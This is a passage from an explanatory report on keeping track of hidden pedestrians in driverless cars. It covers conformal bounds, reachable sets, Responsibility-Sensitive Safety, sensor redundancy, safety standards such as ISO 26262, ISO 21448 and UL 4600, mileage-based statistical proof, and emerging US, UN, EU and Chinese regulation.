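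The guarantee is an average over all the conditions in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of tracks come from daytime, when the bound holds 99% of the time, and 10% from night, when it holds 59% of the time. The bound then holds 95% of the time overall, but a pedestrian crossing at night has much less protection.

If conditions change after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, then changed the obstacles' speeds and destinations. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start using the old calibration, it often violated its safety limits. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when the bounds failed. Bounds enlarged to allow for the change stayed close to the 90% target throughout, but setting them requires estimating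 the size of the change using something the vehicle can measure, such as traffic density.

A change in conditions can also make a bound too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a bound set using data from slow traffic held for 89.7% of slow traffic but 99.8% of faster traffic, because fast vehicles tend to drive straighter. Engineers can't assume from this one case that other changes in conditions will also make road users easier to predict.

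### Planning for everyone who could be hidden

A reachable set contains every place an object could be, given where it might have started and how fast it can move. A planner that avoids the whole set doesn't need to track the object. It accounts for both a woman who walked behind a van and a child who was hidden there all along.

The speed this allows follows from a short calculation. Let *g* be the gap between the van and the car's path, *u* the top speed of a hidden person, *a* the car's braking, and *t* the delay before it brakes. Someone who comes into view at the corner of the van reaches the car's path after *g*/*u* seconds. A car that is too close to stop must get past before then. The distance at which it only just fails to stop is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, which takes *t* + *v*/2*a* seconds to cover at speed *v*. This time must be no longer than *g*/*u*, so

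*v* ≤ 2*a*(*g*/*u* − *t*)

The table uses a gap of 1.5 metres and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The longer delay adds the 0.2 seconds a tracker may spend waiting for a third detection.

| Top speed assumed for a hidden person | Car's speed limit, 0.3 s delay | Car's speed limit, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 2 m/s (hurrying) | 23 km/h | 13 km/h |
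| 3 m/s (running) | 10 km/h | 0 km/h |

A vehicle takes 71 seconds to drive down a 200-metre street lined with parked vans at 10 km/h, compared with 14 seconds at 50 km/h. Driving one metre further from the vans would raise the vehicle's speed limit from 10 to 27 km/h when allowing for a person running out, so changing position can help more than slowing down. If the sets of possible object positions cover every path, the vehicle can't move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

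The guarantee holds only if nobody exceeds the assumed top speed, and a child can run faster than 3 metres per second. Even within that limit, the guarantee only rules out the front of the car hitting a person, who could still run into the car's side. It also depends on correctly identifying which areas are hidden. If the detector misses someone standing in plain view, the planner treats that spot as empty, and the reachable set does not protect them.

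A car that remembers what it recently saw can be less cautious around hidden areas. If it had a clear view behind the van one second ago and nobody was there, a person running at 3 metres per second can have come no more than 3 metres into that area since. Galceran and colleagues used a road model to follow only a hidden vehicle's likely movements. This leaves the car even more room to drive, but the hidden vehicle could be somewhere the model doesn't predict.

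### Safe distances and perception contracts

Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. It turns driving principles, such as not hitting the vehicle ahead and taking care where the view is limited, into formulas that a planner must obey. For following another vehicle, the minimum distance is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + *k*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *k*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*c*

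where *v*₁ is the car's speed, *v*₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at up to *k* during that time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than *c*. The proof shows that if all road users keep to the rules and these limits, they won't collide. A car that keeps to them may still have a crash, but only when someone else breaks a rule or a limit.

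The proof assumes that perception is correct. Suppose both vehicles appear to be travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *k* = 2, *b* = 5 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then 29 metres. If the tracker's estimate is out of date and the vehicle ahead has already slowed to 15 metres per second, the true minimum is 40 metres, so a car keeping only the 29-metre minimum would be 11 metres too close. If the vehicle ahead has no track, the system cannot apply the formula to it. For hidden road users, the framework needs an assumed top speed, just as a reachable set does.

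A perception contract is an explicit assumption about how large perception errors can be. Engineers prove that the controller is safe for every error within that limit. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 metres per second needed 34.6 metres to stop. If the contract limits overestimates of distance to 2 metres, the car can stop in time as long as it starts braking when the estimated distance is at least 36.6 metres. Without repeating the proof, engineers can then test whether perception stays within the 2-metre limit.

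A single error limit has to cover the worst situation, so it can make a car drive too cautiously in others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the limit vary with the system's state, for example allowing larger errors when an object is far away. It uses conformal prediction to set the limits, then mathematically analyzes every state the vehicle could reach with errors inside them. The result depends on conditions matching those in the calibration data. A contract that limits only distance error doesn't cover an object with no estimated distance, so it also needs a clause on how long a track may go missing.

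### Independent sensing and the camera-only dispute

A second sensor can detect what the first one misses, but how much this helps depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a van in the way. The chance that both miss is

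0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Making each sensor better at its own task would barely change this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. These include software as well as obstacles. If both channels feed one tracker and it discards a pedestrian's history, neither sensor can prevent the error.

The rule for combining the channels also affects which errors the car makes. If it brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but reacts to false detections from both. Requiring both channels to agree reduces false braking, but in this example the car would miss a pedestrian about twice as often as with either channel alone. Disagreement between channels can also reveal errors. Kang and colleagues projected lidar boxes onto camera images from nuScenes and flagged mismatches. In 98% of the alarms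 they checked, at least one channel was wrong. The check doesn't identify which one, and it raises no alarm when both miss the same person.

Supporters of camera-only driving, including Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argue that these conflicts make extra sensors dangerous, since the software must choose between them. They also point out that people drive using their eyes, that roads are designed for vision, and that cameras are cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which then supply training data. The argument about conflict has some merit, because radar reflections do create ghost tracks. But when sensors disagree about whether someone is in the road, removing one leaves the question unsettled and takes away the evidence that one of them may be wrong.

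Critics of the camera-only approach reply that several cameras are poor backups for one another because darkness and glare affect them all. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) describes a camera detector that found a nearby vehicle during night driving but missed the pedestrians and buses around it. The detector worked well by day, so more training on night images might have helped. Lidar works at night, so darkness wouldn't make it fail along with the cameras.

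Combining different kinds of sensor should reduce missed detections, though by less than if the sensors failed independently. Waymo's crash record is consistent with this but can't prove it, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, software and operating areas. A direct test would compare how often cameras and lidar miss the same pedestrian with how often each misses one alone, on the same roads.

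### When to stop and when to stay still

An alarm is useful only if the machine has a safe response to it, and the response has to suit how often the alarm is wrong. A monitor that flags a quarter of good frames can't trigger an emergency stop each time, but it could make the car slow slightly or keep an old track longer. Hard braking is better reserved for stronger evidence, such as two sensors detecting something in the car's path.

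Stopping is usually safe on a slow street where following drivers have a clear view. A driver who approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop. At 108 km/h the same driver needs about 109 metres, so a car that stops just beyond a bend on a motorway may cause a crash. Slowing down and continuing to the shoulder would be safer, if perception still works well enough for the car to steer there. A level crossing or a fire station exit is also a bad place to stop.

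Before each movement, the controller developed by Kim and colleagues checks that the robot could still carry out a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as braking. The manoeuvre must avoid every place where nearby objects might be and end in a state from which the robot can safely continue. If the planned movement would make the backup impossible, the controller changes the movement. In simulation, a four-legged robot got through 99.3% of its runs safely among falling fixtures and collapsing stacks, compared with 43.3% for a controller that used only the objects' current positions. The method requires a complete list of the objects that matter, so it doesn't protect against objects the robot never detected.

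If a required prediction is missing, their system assumes the object could be anywhere. That is a good principle after a collision, and it would have ruled out Cruise's pullover in San Francisco. Moving out of traffic is still sensible after many other faults. After a collision, though, the car should stay where it is until a camera with a clear view, a remote operator or someone at the scene has confirmed that nobody is under or against it. An empty list of tracks isn't enough, because the list can also be empty when the system has lost track of someone.

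The same distinction applies to robots. If an arm's control system has low confidence about which bowl it has selected, the arm can stop before touching anything and look again or ask. Once the arm has lifted a full bowl, it still has to find a clear surface to put it down on. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, holding still keeps the hand trapped, so the safe response is to release the pressure without starting a new movement towards the target.

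## Standards, safety cases and proof by miles driven

Before a company puts a driverless car on the road, it has to convince its own engineers, and often a regulator, that the remaining tracking errors are rare enough to accept. Published standards describe how to make that argument but let the company set most of the numbers.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO reviewed and confirmed the part on software, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), in 2024, and now has a working draft of a replacement for another part. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control the car. Higher ratings require more rigorous design and testing. For the most critical functions, the standard suggests a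 target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

A detector can miss a pedestrian far more often than that without any hardware failing. According to ISO, the part of the standard on early design "does not address the nominal performance" of these systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing in them is broken.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that gap. It concerns harm that a system can cause without malfunctioning, because its specification was inadequate or its technology couldn't perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into a hazard. They then change the design, test it in known hazardous situations, and search for unknown ones.

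Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. The code implemented this rule as its designers intended, and no chip failed, so an audit that looked only for faults could have passed the software. Under ISO 21448, the rule is an inadequate specification, the unstable classification is inadequate performance, and the woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road is the triggering condition.

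| Why a track resets | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A memory error corrupts the track | ISO 26262 |
| The design says to delete a track after 20 misses, but a coding error deletes it after 2 | ISO 26262 |
| The design says to discard the history when the class changes | ISO 21448 |
| The detector can't find a dark coat at night | ISO 21448 |

The boundary is less clear in practice because ISO 26262 also covers mistakes in writing safety requirements. If Uber had required its software to preserve every pedestrian's history and an engineer had left that requirement out of the detailed design, the same reset would have counted as a fault.

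*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) describes a study that applied parts of both standards to a generic robotaxi and found 42 potential vehicle-level hazards. The malfunctions it lists include a sensor that detects an object only intermittently, which is how most resets begin. The usual methods of hazard analysis can therefore find this problem, but finding it doesn't determine how rare it must be.

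### AI, safety cases and robots

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the other two standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the system in use. The data requirement matters for hidden pedestrians because the standard labels in Papais and colleagues' experiment left them out.

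UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, now in its third edition, from 2023. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal technical contributor. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor has to review the case, and the company has to use measurements from vehicles in service to check whether its claims still hold. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider but sets no pass mark for perception. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but a weak argument can look complete if the assessor doesn't examine it closely enough.

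Robot standards rely less on recognition. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots. One common safeguard limits the force with which an arm can hit someone. Another keeps the arm far enough from people to stop in time, usually assuming that they walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person can come 0.8 metres closer, so the required gap is at least 0.8 metres plus the arm's movement and the sensor's error. Like the reachable sets described earlier, this gap protects people without the robot having to track which person is which.

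These safeguards don't prevent a robot from picking up the wrong object. A robot that fetches the wrong medicine or cleaning fluid could injure someone even while staying within every force and distance limit. Whoever installs the robot has to identify this hazard in a risk assessment.

### "A pedestrian who becomes hidden is not forgotten"

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false. For the woman behind the van, the claim might be that if the car has had a pedestrian in clear view for half a second and she then passes behind something near the car's path, the planner keeps allowing for her until the car has passed or has a clear view of where she went. The claim applies to city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h and has six subclaims.

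| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The car confirms her track before she disappears | Labelled recordings, sorted by distance, clothing and light |
| 2. The car recognises that its view is blocked | Its computed blind areas, compared with surveyed positions of parked vehicles |
| 3. Her track survives, and its margin of error includes her true position | Recordings in which a second camera films the hidden side |
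| 4. The planner allows for her while she is hidden | Closed-loop simulations run with and without her track |
| 5. When she reappears, the car reconnects her to her history | Track tests with a moving dummy |
| 6. The first five remain true after each software update | The same tests repeated on every release, and a count of lost tracks in service |

The tracker built by Wang and colleagues would fail subclaim 4, because it outputs nothing about a hidden person until she reappears. An argument that showed only that the track survives would hold for this tracker, but the planner would still have no information from it about the person while she was hidden.

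Subclaim 3 is the weakest, because ordinary recordings don't show where a pedestrian was while the car couldn't see her. Engineers can estimate her path by drawing a line from where she disappeared to where she reappeared. But that assumes she kept walking steadily, and the tracker's predictions are usually based on the same assumption, so the two will tend to agree even when both are wrong. People who turned round or got into the van never reappear on the far side, so the test may leave them out, even though a prediction of steady walking is worst in those cases.

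A camera on the other side of the street, or a drone overhead, would fix this. Engineers could also use the footage to measure the errors and set a conformal bound on them. The work is slow because each kind of person and place needs its own recordings; a child retrieving a ball, for example, moves differently from an adult walking to work.

Another option is to change the design so that the claim depends on less. If the planner avoids every position she could reach, her exact position no longer matters. Subclaim 3 then needs only a valid upper bound on how fast people move, and subclaim 2 becomes the one that needs the most support.

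### Three hundred million miles

Counting harm on real roads seems to avoid all this argument. Its weakness is that deaths are rare. If a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate *r* per mile, and the deaths are independent, the chance of none in *n* miles is

*P*(0) = e^(−*rn*)

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate *r* is the rate that would give only a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance. Setting *P*(0), the probability of no deaths, to 0.05 gives *r* = ln 20 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. A fleet therefore needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, roughly what Waymo drove in late 2025, that takes almost three years.

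Any death on the way lengthens the test:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 775 million |

A safe fleet can easily fail the shortest version of the test, which requires 300 million miles without a death. A fleet with a true death rate of half the limit would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times safer than required would fail about a quarter of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of danger, and the company may just need to drive more miles.

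Proving the safety of tracking alone takes even longer. To show that tracking failures cause fewer than one death per billion miles, a company would need to drive three billion miles without a death from that cause and reliably identify the cause of every crash.

The formula also assumes that the miles resemble future driving. Miles on dry suburban streets are weak evidence of how safely a car will drive in a snowy city. Crashes in a fleet also aren't fully independent, as the two Waymo collisions with one towed pickup showed.

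### Why each release reopens the question

The rate *r* applies to only one version of the software. Cruise introduced the fault that caused its bus collision in a release 70 days before the crash, so the millions of miles its cars had driven on earlier versions provided no evidence about that fault. If a company updates its software every four weeks and its cars drive two million miles a week, they drive eight million miles on each version. If there are no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate from those miles alone is 37.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

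Discarding all the miles driven before a software update is too strict. Most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and after a small change, a fleet with a long, good record is more likely to be safe than one with no record. But it is hard to tell which changes are small. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a change to how they predicted other road users' intentions. An engineer might not have expected that change to affect a stationary car waiting for a bus.

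An alternative to counting deaths is to count less severe events, which happen often enough to measure. Suppose cars lose track of a pedestrian near their path once every 10,000 miles. A million miles then yields about 100 losses, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, and a fleet the size of Waymo's would cover that distance in days. Inferring the risk of deaths from less severe events is difficult, however. Uber's crash log before the fatal Tempe crash contained many minor collisions but no sign of trouble with pedestrians. Minor and fatal crashes can have different causes, so an update could reduce one and increase the other. Lost tracks are a better proxy for the danger to pedestrians than minor collisions, as long as the count includes how long each loss lasted and how close the person was.

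California's records of disengagements, when a test car leaves automated mode, are a convenient but potentially misleading proxy for safety. One of the studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues counted 159,840 disengagements over about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or more than four per 100 miles. Two companies accounted for some 147,000 of the reports. In the 2022 and 2023 records, human drivers started 86% of disengagements, sometimes purely out of caution, and only 4% of the reports had a distinct description. Among those with a known cause, prediction was the largest category at 24%, with perception at 17%. A failure to keep track of an object could be recorded under either category, depending on what the company noticed.

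A company can also use simulation to test a new release overnight on every difficult situation its fleet has recorded. This is the quickest way to find out whether an update has broken something that used to work. Simulation's value as proof of safety depends on whether failures in the simulated sensors cluster in the same way as failures in real ones.

Scenario tests put the car, or a simulated copy, in a chosen situation repeatedly. The same arithmetic applies, with runs in place of miles. If the car keeps track of a pedestrian hidden behind a van in 300 runs out of 300, the 95% upper bound on its chance of losing track is about 1%. Suppose a car meets such a situation once every 50 miles. A 1% failure rate would then mean one lost pedestrian every 5,000 miles, or 400 a week across a fleet driving two million miles a week. Most of these pedestrians would come to no harm, because they stay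 on the pavement or the car has room to stop. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take 300,000 runs without a failure, which is practical only in simulation.

These methods work best together. Developers can use scenario tests and simulation to reject a bad release before it reaches the road. Once a release is on the road, they can check it within days by counting lost tracks, and test the whole safety argument over years against the crash record.

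### What the rules require

The US has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards that regulators designed mainly around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NHTSA can investigate defects, require crash reports and order recalls. States control licensing and traffic law.

The federal government published a national strategy in September 2026. It creates no binding obligations but announces work on minimum performance standards for automated driving, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests of "behavioral competencies" and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency is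 also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the rules (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

Congress has considered going further. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, which the manufacturer would give to the government on request. The system would have to "detect and respond appropriately to" pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The bill's definition of driving includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, but doesn't mention tracking them. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). A separate framework for driverless trucks cleared a full committee in May as part of a large transportation bill (Office of Congressman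 Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to reject the transportation bill (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

A United Nations forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, test credibly, submit structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance in use, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The drafts relied more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving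 Systems* (2026). An assessor could therefore accept or reject, on its merits, a manufacturer's argument that its system handles hidden pedestrians safely, but the two would have no shared numerical standard to refer to.

The forum adopted two versions of the rules. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, including the United States, and each country must implement it through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

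The rules also require a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK to change the recorder's provisions on "detected objects". A recorder that stores each object's identity over time, rather than only a list of objects at the moment of impact, would let investigators find when a car lost track of someone.

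The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first covered only limited numbers of each type. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and documents, and test whether the vehicle detects and responds to other road users. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold these vehicles to at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to have the full system working in 2027. The British standard doesn't name failures to track objects over time, but it arguably covers them, because a careful driver who watched someone walk behind a van would remember her.

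By June 2026, China had drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving and was putting it through approval. Wang (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that it includes standardized test scenarios. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), it will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems than the UN rules do. Level 3 systems can ask a human to take over, while Level 4 systems don't need one within set conditions.

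None of the published descriptions of these rules includes a limit on lost tracks or identity switches, or a minimum time that a system must keep tracking a person who is hidden from view. Regulators would have to use general duties to address a tracking failure, such as the duties to detect road users, respond to them and avoid unreasonable risk.

### What became of the Tempe recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't impose them. After the Tempe crash it made six recommendations, and none of them concerned how software should keep an object's history. It asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require an application showing how a company would manage inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It also asked an association of state vehicle agencies to encourage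 other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

The NTSB's central request to NHTSA has not become law. According to Fischer, the self-assessments are voluntary under guidance the agency issued in 2017, and the replacement it is preparing will also be voluntary. NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes since 2021, but those come only after the harm is done. The SELF DRIVE Act would come closer to what the NTSB wanted, though it would let the government request safety cases without requiring it to evaluate every one.

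Uber sold its self-driving division less than three years after the crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two Waymo investigations as ongoing, one into the school bus case in Austin and one into the case of the child struck in Santa Monica.

### Regulating parts or results

Many regulators and companies want rules about what a vehicle does rather than what parts it contains. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), prescriptive requirements written for 1970s and 1980s technology "can stifle innovative technologies". Morrison makes the same argument about requiring brake pedals and mirrors in cars that no human will drive.

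The case against a fixed rule is stronger for tracking than for mirrors. A limit on identity switches would make no sense for an end-to-end network that assigns no identities, so it would push companies towards explicit tracks whether or not these are safer. Companies would also tune their systems to the required score. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados found that trackers with the same overall score behaved very differently when a person disappeared, so a regulator who picked the wrong score could certify the worse tracker. And if a rule took five years to write, the kind of tracker it described might no longer be in use.

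People who want rules on components reply that results come too late and too rarely. On the arithmetic above, a regulator would have to wait years for enough deaths to establish a rate, and the software would have changed many times by then. A component test can run on every release before anyone is at risk. Aircraft and medical devices must meet requirements on individual parts for much the same reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that safety groups generally favour more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, though that is not the same as asking for a tracking standard.

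A regulator can test a specific behaviour without specifying how the car produces it. The US rule on automatic emergency braking already does this for ordinary cars. In one of its tests, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles and the car has to stop in time. NHTSA has moved to delay the rule's deadline by two years, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

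That test measures only how quickly a car reacts, because the dummy is out of view from the start. To test whether the car keeps track of a pedestrian it can no longer see, the dummy would walk along the pavement in view, pass behind a van and step out at the far end. In half the runs it would stay behind the van. The car would pass if it slowed down in time in both cases and then drove on once it had a clear view of the space the van had hidden. A car that lost track of the dummy would fail, as would one that kept braking when nothing was in its way. The same test could be used for end-to-end networks and modular systems. The regulator would need to vary the van, the timing and the dummy's speed from run to run, or companies would train their cars to recognise the test.
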